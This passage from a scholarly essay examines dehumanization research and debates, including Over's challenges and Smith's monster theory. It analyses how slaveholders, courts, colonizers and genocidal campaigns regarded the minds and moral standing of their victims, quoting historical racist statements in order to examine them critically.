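A different intervention corrects people's beliefs about how others see them. In *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta perceptions*, Landry, Schooler and Willer tested it on American partisans, who overestimate how much the other party dehumanizes them. Across three studies with 4,154 people, correcting this belief reduced participants' own dehumanization of the other party, and the effect was still present a week later. The reduction also predicted less anti-democratic hostility, but this association does not show that the drop in dehumanization caused the lower hostility.

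Beyond Conflict's *A New Approach to Target Dehumanization* argues that the distinction between dehumanization and dislike matters in practice for programs meant to reduce hostility. That is plausible, but the material about Russian soldiers reduced both, so a program may not have to choose between them. Getting people to take part may be harder. Participants in the 2025 experiment were paid to read the article and watch the videos, and Landry and colleagues doubt that people who firmly believe a group is subhuman would choose to.

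## Whether cruelty requires seeing the victim as human

People who rate a group low on the Ascent scale are more likely to support violence against it. But lynch mobs, torturers and camp guards have forced their victims to confess or beg, which a farmer does not do to rats before poisoning them. Several philosophers and psychologists conclude that the attackers must have recognized their victims as human.

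### The argument from humiliation

The argument has three steps:

1. Perpetrators humiliate their victims, punish them and demand their submission.
2. Only a being with a human mind can feel humiliated, bear guilt or submit.
3. Perpetrators therefore see their victims as human.

A version of the argument that persecutors recognize their victims as human goes back at least to 1680, when the clergyman Morgan Godwyn, whom Smith quotes, mocked slaveholders for calling enslaved people brutes while appointing some of them as overseers. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in 2008 that persecutors acknowledge their victims' humanity in the act of humiliating and torturing them, because people reserve such treatment for creatures with intentions, desires and projects. Johannes Lang (2010) applied similar reasoning to violence in the Nazi camps, and Paul Bloom defended the argument in The New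 Yorker in 2017.

The philosopher Kate Manne (2016) emphasizes resentment and blame, which people normally direct only at those they hold responsible for their actions. One of her examples is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. He was enraged because he knew women could choose whom to love and had not chosen him.

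Perpetrators of many atrocities do behave as the argument describes. In *The Problem of Humanity and the Problem of Monstrosity*, Smith recounts the lynching of Sam Hose, a young Black man in Georgia accused of murder and rape. In front of a crowd that grew to more than a thousand, the mob cut off his ears, fingers and genitals and then burned him to death. The killers treated this as punishment for his supposed crimes. But the argument does not apply to a pilot who bombs a village, since he may never see the people he kills or care whether they feel ashamed.

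The claim that perpetrators must see a human mind in their victims is weakest when they want submission, since riders demand that from horses. People also blame things that aren't human. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, point out that people shout at computers as if the machines had misbehaved on purpose. But brief anger at a computer is a poor comparison for a lynching that spectators traveled to by excursion train. Humiliating victims and treating them as guilty is good evidence that the perpetrators thought they had minds.

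Perpetrators who humiliate a victim do not necessarily grant him moral standing, just as an interrogator can rely on a prisoner's pain without granting him any. A guard who makes a prisoner crawl could believe that the prisoner belongs to an inferior kind of being that can feel shame. Such humiliation is therefore evidence mainly against theories that perpetrators fail to notice their victims' minds.

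### Over's seven challenges

Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, made the humiliation argument part of her wider attack on the dehumanization hypothesis. Her challenges are:

1. **People also compare their own side to animals.** Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag.
2. **Propagandists describe their targets in terms that fit only humans.** A Nazi text of 1939 called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and thieves.
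3. **Associating two things is different from thinking them alike.** A rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square.
4. **People deny outgroups some mental states but credit them with others.** They criticize drug addicts, for example, for being greedy.
5. **Standard lists of human traits leave out spite and jealousy.** Over suspects that people would have named such traits if researchers had asked how humans differ from angels.
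6. **Perpetrators often attack people because of their human qualities.** The humiliation argument belongs here, along with the point that only humans can be traitors or criminals.
7. **Seeing a being as less than human does not always put it at risk.** Parents cherish babies who have little refinement or reason, and donors pay to protect pandas.

Over also suggests that animal insults get their force from the reputation of the particular animal. Calling a group "enemies" implies only that they are a threat, while calling them "lice" also implies that they are dirty, low in status and all alike. Calling them "pandas" would be strange but not very offensive, although pandas are no more human than lice. On this view, a propagandist can use an animal insult without believing that anyone is less than human.

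### Replies from psychologists

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over attacks a straw man. They say psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree and do not claim that people place their victims outside the human species. Someone can regard another person as a lesser human and still expect him to feel shame, so humiliation is compatible with their view.

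This answers the objection, but it makes the link with violence harder to explain. If an attacker sees his victim as only somewhat less human, it is unclear why the usual restraints on harming people should stop working. Vaes and colleagues reply that most recent research does not claim that dehumanization causes harm by removing restraints, which is only one of several possible links. Their reply is fair for studies of who is thought to feel nostalgia, but it leaves unexplained much of what the early theorists wanted the concept to explain.

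Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also think the challenges are exaggerated. They say that most of Over's examples refute only the extreme claim that people see victims, and nobody else, as identical to non-humans and that harm inevitably follows. They say they know of no researcher who makes this claim. They also object to Manne's remark, which Over repeats, that there is no sense in reminding a rat that it is a rat. If calling people rats is evidence that the speaker knows they are human, it is hard to see what he could say that would be evidence of the opposite.

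But they accept that two of the challenges expose untested assumptions. The humiliation argument casts doubt on the assumption that recognizing a humanlike mind is enough to arouse moral concern. The example of babies casts doubt on whether a being needs human mental traits to receive that concern. People who regard an embryo as a human life may want to protect it whatever they think of its mind.

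They suggest that people judge humanness by resemblance to a typical human. A villain may seem to have a complex mind but still seem untypical because he has no conscience. They think researchers should use the word "dehumanization" only when such a judgement makes people reluctant to count someone as human, and should otherwise say that people are denying someone emotions or mental capacities. This is a sensible rule, and many studies of subtle dehumanization might not meet it, since infrahumanization is only weakly related to Ascent ratings.

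### Smith's account of monsters

Smith's claim that perpetrators see their victims as both human and subhuman partly answers the humiliation argument. His original theory included only the subhuman essence. He revised it in 2016 because perpetrators often acknowledge that their victims are human, according to the University of New England's *David Livingstone Smith publishes new views on dehumanization*.

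In Smith's account, the contradiction develops in stages. People tend to think that a hidden essence makes something a member of its kind, so they can accept that a being looks human without being human. Politicians, clergy or scientists then tell them that a certain group is subhuman, often after frightening them about it. People defer to such authorities even against the evidence of their senses, just as they believe a physicist who says that a solid chair is mostly empty space. But they cannot stop seeing the members of the group as human. They are left with two incompatible pictures of the group, and their attention shifts between them.

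Smith thinks this combination is disturbing because it crosses what people take to be a natural boundary. He adapts the idea from the philosopher Noël Carroll's work on horror fiction and calls the effect "metaphysical threat". A wolf is dangerous, but a werewolf is horrifying because it is both wolf and man. When people also believe that a group is physically dangerous, they come to see its members as monsters. Smith accepts the odd consequence that people who regard others as nothing more than animals are probably not dehumanizing them.

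One of Smith's examples is Maria, who took part in a 1993 pogrom in Hadareni, Romania, in which a mob killed Roma men and destroyed thirteen homes. She told a reporter that "Gypsies are not really people", but also called them criminals. Critics of the dehumanization hypothesis can read "not really people" as an insult. Smith thinks Maria held both beliefs and shifted between them.

Her words fit either reading, so Smith relies on clearer testimony. Werner Catel, a German professor of pediatrics who was involved in the Nazi program that killed disabled children, said in a 1964 interview that such children were not human and never would be. This is hard to dismiss as name-calling, since he was explaining at length why doctors should be allowed to kill them. But it shows only that some people mean the denial literally, not that Catel also saw the children as human. The press coverage of Sam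 Hose fits the theory better, since newspapers called him a "monster in human form". But Smith acknowledges that there is no record of what the men who killed Hose were thinking.

It is also unclear how the contradiction would make violence easier. Smith holds that people have strong inhibitions against killing other humans and that dehumanization helps disable those inhibitions. But if killers still see their victims as human, the inhibitions should still apply. Smith could answer that horror and fear overpower them. In that case, violence might become easier mainly because of fear, and people can fear an enemy they regard as fully human.

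In her reply to the commentaries, Over asks what evidence could show that Smith's new theory is false. Propaganda that calls people vermin supports the theory's claim that they are seen as subhuman, and propaganda that calls them traitors supports its claim that they are seen as human. She also offers the counterexample of cartoon animals, which are part human and part animal but do not horrify anyone. This counterexample is weak because viewers know that the characters do not exist, but her question about evidence is harder to answer.

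Over proposes that researchers count both kinds of description in Nazi propaganda and Rwandan radio broadcasts, including examples that count against dehumanization. Landry, Orr and Mere have since analyzed how Nazi propagandists wrote about Jewish people's minds, in *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022). Counts would show how common animal comparisons are but could not easily settle the dispute with Smith. If the comparisons are just one kind of insult, they should appear alongside words such as "traitor", but Smith's theory also predicts this mixture. A better test would be whether people who see a group as both human and subhuman find it creepier than equally hostile people who see it as only one or the other.

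### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

The humiliation argument is about people who want their victims to suffer. Many perpetrators want something else, such as money or land, and the suffering is only a side effect. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested whether denial of mind matters more in such cases. People commit instrumental violence to gain something, and moral violence because they think the victim deserves it. The researchers predicted that denial of mind would make people more willing to harm for gain, by making them indifferent to the victim's suffering, but would not encourage moral violence, because a person who wants to punish someone needs a victim who can be guilty, suffer and understand why.

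The researchers ran five online experiments with 1,365 Americans. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as a failure to consider another person's mind, and measured it by asking participants how capable the victims were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating.

In the first experiment (187 people), participants who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (r = −0.39). How much mind participants saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their approval of executions and killing in war (r = −0.01). The first correlation combines sweatshop workers with laboratory animals, so part of it may reflect opinions about animals rather than about people.

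The second experiment (101 people) avoided this by asking everyone about drone strikes. Some participants read about strikes that killed Iraqi civilians, and those who saw less mind in the civilians tended to approve of the strikes more (r = −0.34). Others read about strikes that killed ISIS terrorists, and their approval was not significantly related to how much mind they saw in the terrorists (r = 0.11).

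The other three experiments used imaginary situations. In one, participants said how willing they would be to break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read only that he was a "man", and the rest read that he was John, 29, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. In the last two experiments, some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish him for being evil, and then rated his mind. Others rated his mind without imagining any harm.

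| Experiment | Comparison | For money | As punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a thumb (363 people) | Willingness to harm: "man" vs. John | 4.64 vs. 3.90 | 4.04 vs. 4.13 |
| Pricking a finger (352 people) | Mind attributed: harm imagined vs. not | 3.91 vs. 4.46 | 3.98 vs. 3.78 |
| Pricking a sleeping stranger's finger (362 people) | Mind attributed: harm imagined vs. not | 2.99 vs. 2.85 | 3.60 vs. 2.98 |

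The thumb experiment is the only one that tests whether denying someone's mind makes people more willing to harm him, and its result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants were more willing to hurt the "man" than John for money, but not as punishment. The difference between these effects was only marginally significant (P = 0.086). Calling someone a "man" is also a mild form of dehumanization, if it is one at all. Participants may have been less willing to hurt John only because they knew more about him. The successful 2024 replication makes the effect on harm for money more credible.

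The finger experiments test the reverse, whether harming someone leads people to deny him a mind. Participants who imagined hurting a stranger who was awake for money credited him with less of a mind. Those who imagined punishing a sleeping stranger credited him with more, as if they needed someone who could understand the punishment. Both patterns fit the theory, and the contrast between hurting for money and punishing was statistically significant in each experiment.

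Fincher and colleagues objected in a published response that Rai, Valdesolo and Graham had defined dehumanization too narrowly and left out other forms that might contribute to moral violence. In *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018), Rai and colleagues called their narrow definition "a feature, not a bug" and answered that the broader forms were vaguely defined and that their critics had not disputed the findings.

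The narrow definition makes the results easier to interpret, because it separates denying someone's mind from insulting them. But the conclusion applies only to denial of mind, and other measures give different results. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt toward criminals also dehumanized them more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37. Rai and colleagues object that this kind of measure includes unflattering traits such as coldness and lack of refinement, so outrage alone could raise the score.

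That objection applies less easily to the surveys by Landry and colleagues, who controlled for dislike. Their American participants rated groups including terrorists and pedophiles, whom many people would say deserve punishment. Blatant dehumanization therefore seems to accompany moral violence, although denial of mind apparently does not. These findings are compatible because a low Ascent rating may express moral condemnation without denying any mental capacity.

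### A paid killing and a revenge killing

A gunman paid to shoot a shopkeeper he has never met does not need to doubt the shopkeeper's agency. He has to assume that the shopkeeper follows a routine, may notice a stranger and will try to escape. The thought of the shopkeeper's fear and pain could hold him back, so it would help him most to deny that the shopkeeper can experience them, or that the shopkeeper has the moral standing to make them count.

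The evidence weakly supports the same view. In the drone experiment, approval of strikes that killed civilians was most closely related to doubts about the civilians' capacity for experience (r = −0.44). *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023) concluded that seeing animals as more capable of experience makes people less willing to harm them for gain, separately from any effect of seeing them as having agency. But that conclusion rests on a statistical analysis of indirect effects, and the overall effect on willingness to harm was not always clear.

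Even these denials are not necessary. The gunman might recognize everything the shopkeeper stands to lose and want the money more. He might also get drunk first or shoot from a distance. Smith lists intoxicants and long-range weapons among the other ways people have overcome their reluctance to kill.

A woman who kills the man who murdered her son needs him to have agency, because otherwise he would not be to blame. If she wants him to suffer and to know why, she also needs him to be capable of experience and to understand what is happening. Denying his mind would defeat the purpose of the revenge. She has to deny only part of his moral standing, the right to live, which she thinks he has forfeited. She may call him an animal and mean only that he is wicked.

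When someone who wants a victim to suffer hires a gunman, the gunman may find the killing easier if he ignores the victim's pain, while the person who hired him wants that pain to be real. Large campaigns of violence can also combine people with different motives. Rai and colleagues suggest that when the Nazis compared Jewish people to rats, the main effect may have been to reduce the German public's sympathy for them, not to increase Nazi officials' hatred. Their experiments did not test this, but it would explain how dehumanizing propaganda could contribute to mass murder even if the most hateful killers did not need it.

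## What slaveholders and colonizers believed about the minds of those they ruled

Rai and colleagues asked people to imagine hurting a stranger for money. Slaveholders and colonial officials harmed people for gain over whole lifetimes, knew many of them by name, and wrote a good deal about what they thought those people could feel and understand. Their writings help show which attitudes were present in each case: denying that people were human, denying them particular mental capacities, denying them moral standing, or hating them. These writings are imperfect evidence of belief because many writers were defending slavery or conquest against critics. Court rulings and military orders are often more revealing, since the men who wrote them had to deal with what the people they ruled could do.

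### Aristotle's natural slave

Aristotle argued in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC, that some people are slaves by nature and are better off under a master. In his account, a natural slave, unlike an animal, can "apprehend" reason but does not have it himself. He can follow an instruction and see the point of it. Later in the same book, Aristotle adds that the slave lacks the capacity to deliberate, which women have without authority and children have only in an immature form.

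In Aristotle's theory, natural slaves therefore lack one part of agency, the ability to govern themselves. Malle's modern surveys found a similar division within agency, between understanding what is going on and governing oneself. Aristotle counted natural slaves as human beings and did not claim that they felt less pain. He compared them with tame animals and called the ox "the poor man's slave", but he was comparing their use, since both supply bodily labor. He gave the slave's interests some weight, insisting that slavery benefited the slave, but he gave no weight to the slave's consent.

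Aristotle admitted that the theory did not fit many actual slaves. They often lacked the strong bodies he expected, and some people from respected families were slaves only because they had been captured and sold. It is also hard to separate following reason from deliberating, since a slave sent to market with money has to decide what to buy. Scholars still disagree about what sort of "nature" Aristotle meant, as Borçin (2024) notes in *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle*.

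### Jefferson on grief and reason

Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people in Virginia, compared Black and white people one faculty at a time in Query XIV of *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785). He judged Black people equal in memory, "much inferior" in reason and dull in imagination. He thought their love was more desire than tender sentiment. "Their griefs are transient," he wrote, and he believed they felt misfortunes less and forgot them sooner.

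Jefferson's view of Black people resembles infrahumanization. He granted them ardor, bravery and sensation, but denied them feelings that last or require reflection. He acknowledged that they had some capacity for experience, writing that there was "misery enough" among them. He also credited them with a conscience. He blamed theft by enslaved people on their situation, and asked whether a slave might not justifiably take a little from a man who had taken everything from him.

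Thomas Jefferson had poor evidence for his claims that Black people reasoned less well than white people and soon forgot their griefs. He thought enslaved people showed a lack of reflection by falling asleep when they had nothing to do, but he also wrote that after a hard day's work they would sit up until midnight or later for the slightest amusement. He dismissed Phillis Wheatley's poems as beneath criticism and suggested that someone else might have improved the letters of Ignatius Sancho, another Black writer. He contradicted his claim about grief when he argued that freed people could not remain in Virginia, partly because he feared that their "ten thousand recollections" of the injuries they had suffered would help bring on a war between the races.

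In the *Notes*, Jefferson called Black inferiority "a suspicion only" while proposing gradual emancipation followed by resettlement elsewhere. Almost thirty years later, he told a correspondent that whatever Black people's degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights", since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the lord of anyone else. On that principle, even an accurate finding that someone reasons badly could not justify enslaving him. Jefferson continued to hold people as property even though he rejected this justification for it.

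### Cartwright's invented diseases

Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, described resistance to slavery as illness. In 1851 he published a paper that presented enslavement as a medical necessity, according to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005). Cartwright's *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* claims that drapetomania, a disease of the mind, made enslaved people run away, and that dysaesthesia aethiopica made them break tools, cut up crops while hoeing and neglect their work.

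Cartwright wrote that the damage enslaved workers did "appears as if intentional" but came mostly from a dull mind and insensible nerves. He compared the sufferer to an "automaton or senseless machine" who seemed to feel no pain under punishment. The diagnosis denied both agency and experience where admitting them would have been most awkward for a slaveholder, since workers who felt the whip had reason to protest and might be ruining crops on purpose to do so.

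Other parts of the text fit badly with the diagnosis. Cartwright reported that overseers called the second disease "rascality", a word that blames the person for misbehaving. He observed that people ran away from masters who treated them cruelly or denied them necessities, as anyone of sound mind might. He advised masters to find out why people were dissatisfied and remove the cause. For those who sulked without cause he recommended whipping, a punishment that works only if the person can feel it. It is unclear how many slaveholders believed him, and the overseers' word is probably better evidence of how people on plantations interpreted the behavior.

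### Property and criminal in one person

American courts had to consider what a slave was, because enslaved people came before them as defendants, victims and beneficiaries of wills. In *Federalist 54* (1788), James Madison set out the Southern view that slaves had a "mixt character of persons and of property". The law let masters sell them, as they sold animals. But it also protected their lives against violence by others and punished them for violence they committed, and so treated each of them as "a moral person".

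In *United States v. Amy* (1859), a federal court in Virginia tried an enslaved woman named Amy for stealing a letter from the mail, under a statute that prescribed prison for "any person" who did so. According to the court's report of the case, her owner's lawyer argued that a slave was legally a thing and not a person. If slaves were persons under the act, he said, Amy would be entitled to a jury of her equals, meaning twelve slaves. He thought she should be whipped and sent back to work. The prosecutor replied that the best proof that she was a person was to look at her.

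Chief Justice Roger Taney, who had ruled two years earlier in the Dred Scott case that Black Americans could not be citizens, upheld the conviction. He wrote that a slave had a "twofold character", and that as a person Amy had to obey the law. He also wrote that slaves feared imprisonment as much as free people did and felt it as severely. Taney recognized both her agency and her capacity for experience in order to imprison her. The lawyer who denied that she was a legal person was trying to protect her owner's claim to her labor, so neither side was arguing for her freedom.

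According to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*, Mann shot and wounded Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired from her owner, as she fled a punishment. A jury convicted him of battery, but the North Carolina Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1829. Judge Thomas Ruffin's opinion, which the Caselaw Access Project reproduces, depends on what an enslaved person understands. He wrote that no moral argument could persuade slaves to work willingly, because even "the most stupid must feel and know" that they were not working for their own happiness. Only absolute power over their bodies, he concluded, could make them obey.

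Ruffin denied Lydia moral standing because he thought her mind would see through any justification for slavery. He also wrote that, as a principle of moral right, everyone must privately reject his own rule. This is strong evidence that a judge could authorize extreme cruelty without convincing himself that the victim was an animal or could not suffer.

### Tamed animals or exploited people

Because the law treated slaves as livestock, some historians think slavery was modelled on the taming of animals. David Brion Davis took up this argument, which he credited to Karl Jacoby, in The New York Review of Books (1996). People who domesticated sheep, cattle and horses developed collars, chains, whips and branding irons, and in Jacoby's account they later used similar means on human captives. Davis noted that slaveholders in ancient Mesopotamia branded slaves and priced them in cows and pigs,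 and that traders in Lisbon in the 1400s stripped the first African captives and sold them like livestock.

Domestication also made animals more submissive and juvenile, and Davis thought many slaveholders wanted the same result in people. He saw this wish in the American stereotype of "Sambo", the docile, childish and dependent slave. No enslaved population lived in isolation long enough to change by heredity, so the stereotype described the masters' ideal. Davis stressed that the attempt failed. Slaves ran away, rebelled and outwitted their masters, as lawmakers knew.

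The animal comparison explains much about how masters treated slaves and what they wanted from them. It explains less about what masters believed, because a captor can chain a prisoner whatever he thinks of the prisoner's mind. The claim about origins is also hard to test, because slavery almost certainly existed before the earliest legal codes, and the first people to enslave captives left no explanation of what they were doing. The comparison has not always encouraged cruelty, either. Samuel Moyn argues, in a chapter summarized by ESCLH (2024), a legal history society, that a little over two hundred years ago it began to support efforts to reduce physical cruelty to both slaves and animals, and eventually abolitionism.

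In *To Remake the World*, Walter Johnson (2016) argues that slavery depended on the human capacities of enslaved people, and he rejects the idea that slaveholders had to dehumanize people before they could abuse them. Masters valued enslaved people because they could learn, manipulated them through their desires and controlled them through their fears. In his view, even the worst violence relied on victims who could register the slaveholder's power. Johnson also thinks the word "dehumanization" is harmful, because it suggests that enslaved people lost their humanity and that historians have to prove it again.

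Johnson's case is strongest where masters needed abilities that no animal has, since oxen share some of the capacities on his list, such as working, reproducing and fearing the whip. In the 1850s, for example, an enslaved man named Simon Gray captained a Mississippi flatboat, paid wages to a crew that included white men and handled large sums of money. Whoever entrusted him with the boat must have thought him capable of planning. Gray is one of Davis's examples, which suggests that Davis and Johnson disagree less about what masters knew than about whether "dehumanization" is the right word for what masters did. In a reply to Johnson, Sinha sides with him against the comparison with domestication.

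Neither reading quite covers the view that Zimmerman, another respondent, attributes to Aristotle and the American proslavery writer George Fitzhugh. In this view, full humanity was something a ruling few could achieve through the forced labor of everyone else. Someone who thinks this way can call slaves less than fully human without doubting that they belong to the species, though the same would apply to most free people.

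### Social death

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson describes what enslaved people lost without assuming that their masters doubted that they had minds. He defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means a slave has no legally enforceable ties to parents, children or any community except through the master. Dishonor means he has no public worth of his own to defend. Patterson calls this condition social death.

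He quotes a formerly enslaved man, Mr. Reed, who remembered his master tying up and whipping his older sister for breaking a clock. Their mother, father and the other children stood there, unable to help her. The master didn't need to believe that the parents felt nothing, because the law gave them no claim on their daughter. In the terms used here, social death is a loss of moral standing that leaves agency and experience intact.

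Patterson's evidence included 66 slaveholding societies selected from a standard sample of 186 cultures, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. He concludes that every slaveholding society recognized slaves as persons in law, since all of them held slaves responsible for their offenses. He calls the idea that a slave was a mere thing a fiction that legal philosophers took more seriously than practicing lawyers did. This understates the idea's influence in the American South, where judges sometimes relied on it to decide cases.

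The term "social death" can also mislead readers who take it to describe how enslaved people lived. It better describes what masters and courts imposed on them, which they did not necessarily accept. Brown (2009) criticizes scholars who have followed Patterson too closely and overlooked events such as the funeral at which captives aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* renewed their social ties. Patterson himself wrote that slaves' love for their relatives worked against their masters' efforts.

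### The dispute over Indigenous reason

The Spanish conquest in the Americas raised the question of whether Indigenous people had enough reason to become Christians and govern themselves. In the 1537 bull *Sublimis Deus*, Pope Paul III condemned those who said that Indigenous people should be treated as "dumb brutes created for our service" and were incapable of receiving the faith. He declared that they were truly human and able to understand Christianity, and that no one should take their liberty or property even if they remained outside the Church.

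The bull is evidence that some colonizers denied Indigenous people reason, though it comes from their opponent. But Spanish conquerors also acted as if Indigenous people could reason. From 1513, they were supposed to read a text called the *Requerimiento* aloud before attacking. It ordered listeners to submit to the Crown and said that if they refused, any deaths would be their own fault. Often nobody present could translate it, so the Spaniards were blaming people for a choice they had no real chance to understand.

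In 1550 and 1551, Charles V had a panel of theologians and jurists meet at Valladolid to consider whether Spain could lawfully make war on Indigenous people before preaching to them. The humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that it could, because Indigenous people were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense, they had committed idolatry and other crimes against natural law, war would save the victims of human sacrifice, and conquest would make it easier to spread the faith.

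Sepúlveda wrote in a dialogue that Indigenous Americans were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults and women to men. He knew that the Mexicans had cities, rulers and trade, but said this proved only that they were not bears or monkeys wholly without reason. He denied that they had enough agency to govern themselves. He could not deny them much more, because he wanted to convert them and hold them guilty of crimes, and both required them to have minds.

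Bartolomé de las Casas, a bishop who had lived in the Americas for decades and had once held Indigenous laborers himself, replied that some people might lack the reason to govern themselves, but that nature produces them only rarely, as it does people with missing limbs. Whole nations with laws, cities and skilled crafts, he said, could not belong to that class. He even argued that human sacrifice could follow from an understandable mistake, since people who believed in a god might reason that they owed it the most valuable thing they had.

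Las Casas also argued that Christians had to love even the crudest barbarian as a neighbor and win him over gently, however poorly he reasoned. If Aristotle disagreed, Las Casas was ready to say "Good-bye, Aristotle". This argument separates moral standing from mental capacity, as Jefferson's letter later did. The judges reached no agreed verdict. Recognizing one group's humanity did not reliably lead people to recognize another's. In 1516 Las Casas had proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the colonies to relieve Indigenous workers, a proposal he later bitterly regretted.

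### Colonized people as children

Comparing colonized people to children denied them the agency of adults, but colonizers who made the comparison could still feel real affection for them. Frederick Lugard, a British governor of Nigeria, wrote in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922) that the typical African had the virtues and defects of "attractive children". Lugard described the typical African as courageous, courteous and fond of music, but lacking in self-control and foresight. Like Jefferson, he thought that Africans grieved little over the past.

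Albert Schweitzer is a harder case, because he gave much of his life to treating the sick at a hospital in what is now Gabon. In *On the Edge of the Primeval Forest*, he wrote that "the negro is a child" and that nothing could be done with children without authority. He told Africans, in effect, that he was their brother, but their elder brother. He clearly cared about his patients' pain and gave great weight to their interests, but he gave much less weight to their own judgement about those interests.

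Comparing ruled people to children resembles the "pitying" dehumanization that Fiske described. It also gave rulers a reason to ignore refusal, since an adult may overrule a child for the child's own good. Applied consistently, the comparison would have limited colonial power, because parents expect to lose their authority once a child reaches a certain age. But colonial officials who spoke of guardianship seldom said when it would end.

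### What the orders and newspapers said during two campaigns of killing

German settlers in South West Africa, now Namibia, sometimes openly denied that Africans were human. In a 1900 petition defending flogging, residents of Windhoek wrote that a white man who had lived among "natives" found it almost impossible to regard them as human in the European sense. But the petitioners also said that Africans needed long training, which would make no sense if they thought Africans were a separate species.

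The Herero rose against German rule in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred Germans. General Lothar von Trotha defeated them in August and drove the survivors into the Omaheke desert. On October 2 he issued an order addressed to the Herero, accusing them of murder, theft, cowardice and mutilating wounded soldiers. He offered a reward to anyone who handed over a Herero leader. He declared that the Herero were no longer German subjects and that his troops would shoot every Herero man found within the colony's borders, armed or not. He said he would drive women and children away or have them shot at.

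Trotha treated the Herero as agents when he wrote to them, accused them of cowardice and tried to bribe them to betray their leaders. But he withdrew their moral standing by declaring them outside German protection, and he presented the killing as punishment. In April 1905 he threatened the Nama, who had also rebelled, with the same fate, and asked them where the Herero were now. Tens of thousands of Herero and about 10,000 Nama died, many of them in the desert or in labor camps.

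The German General Staff's official history, written for readers at home, compared the Herero to a wounded animal that German troops hunted from one waterhole to the next. The comparison may have made the deaths easier for German readers to accept, but General Lothar von Trotha's order, which led to many of them, did not rely on it. Trotha wanted to destroy the Herero as an enemy, which Theodor Leutwein, the colony's governor, opposed partly because he wanted to exploit the abilities the colony needed from them as cattle breeders and laborers.

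The killing in California was less centralized. Madley (2016), in *An American Genocide*, estimates that non-Indians killed about 9,500 to 16,000 California Indians from 1846 to 1873. Over roughly the same period, disease, hunger, forced labor and violence reduced the Native population from perhaps 150,000 to about 30,000. In 1851 the state's first governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct. Yet in the same message he attributed Indian raids to the love of fame and property, which he said was common to all men. He regarded extermination as the outcome of a conflict between two groups of human beings.

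In 1853 the *Yreka Herald* called for a war of extermination and said the first man to speak of peace should be regarded as a traitor. In 1866 the *Chico Courant* called it a mercy to exterminate the "red devils". Devils are wicked but have minds, so the phrase expresses hatred more clearly than it denies mental capacity. According to testimony from 1860, H. L. Hall, who led attacks on the Yuki people, wanted only men who would kill children too, because "a nit would make a louse". The saying compares the Yuki to lice and treats children who had done nothing as future enemies.

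These quotations show what people could say in public, but not how many agreed. Some Californians disagreed. Bret Harte, then a young journalist, condemned a massacre of Wiyot people near Eureka in 1860 and left the area soon afterwards.

### Agency denied where it would have implied rights

The Alabama case *Creswells v. Walker* (1861) shows how people in power could recognize enslaved people's agency for one purpose and deny it for another. A slaveholder had instructed his executor to take the people he enslaved to a free state or to Liberia, whichever they preferred, or to let them remain in slavery if they chose. Justice R. W. Walker of the state's supreme court wrote that slaves "are endowed with intellect, conscience, and will", and that this was why they could commit crimes. But he held that choosing freedom was a civil act, that a slave had "no legal mind" for civil acts, and that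 a bequest of freedom that depended on such a choice was therefore void.

Walker took the phrase from a North Carolina ruling, also in the Caselaw Access Project, about Andrew Shaw, an enslaved man who had signed a promissory note. Shaw evidently understood borrowing well enough for someone to accept his signature, but the court held that he could not make a contract "in the nature of things". If he had signed as his master's agent, the law would have treated the agreement as the master's own act, so Shaw could use his judgement to create obligations for his owner's benefit but not for his own.

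Thomas Cobb, who wrote a treatise on slave law, had already objected that a person without a will could not be responsible for crimes. Walker replied that the law recognized the slave's will in criminal cases and ignored it in civil ones. Courts in six other Southern states had accepted bequests that let slaves choose freedom, so nothing about enslaved people's minds required his ruling. His stated reason was that public policy allowed no status between slavery and freedom, and a slave who could make a binding choice would have had such a status. Cox's *The Alabama Supreme Court on Slaves* notes that the court recognized slaves as persons mainly when they committed crimes or were victims of them.

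An 1850 California law allowed courts to have Indians whipped for theft but not to convict a white man on an Indian's testimony. Legislators thus held Indians responsible for their crimes but did not consider them credible enough to accuse a white man. Sepúlveda likewise thought Indigenous people responsible for idolatry but unfit to rule themselves. Cartwright attributed enslaved people's escapes and sabotage to disease, though these acts look like deliberate resistance.

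The pattern has limits, because recognizing agency was not enough to secure rights. Ruffin admitted that enslaved people understood their situation and still gave masters absolute power. Trotha had no need to deny the Herero's agency, because he had already decided that they had no claim on him and he wanted to blame them. The selective denials are also weak evidence of sincere belief, since Walker affirmed and denied the same people's will in a single opinion. He needed only a rule that disregarded their choice, whether or not he believed they could make one. Whether profit shaped such beliefs is a separate question.

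## Dehumanization in the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide

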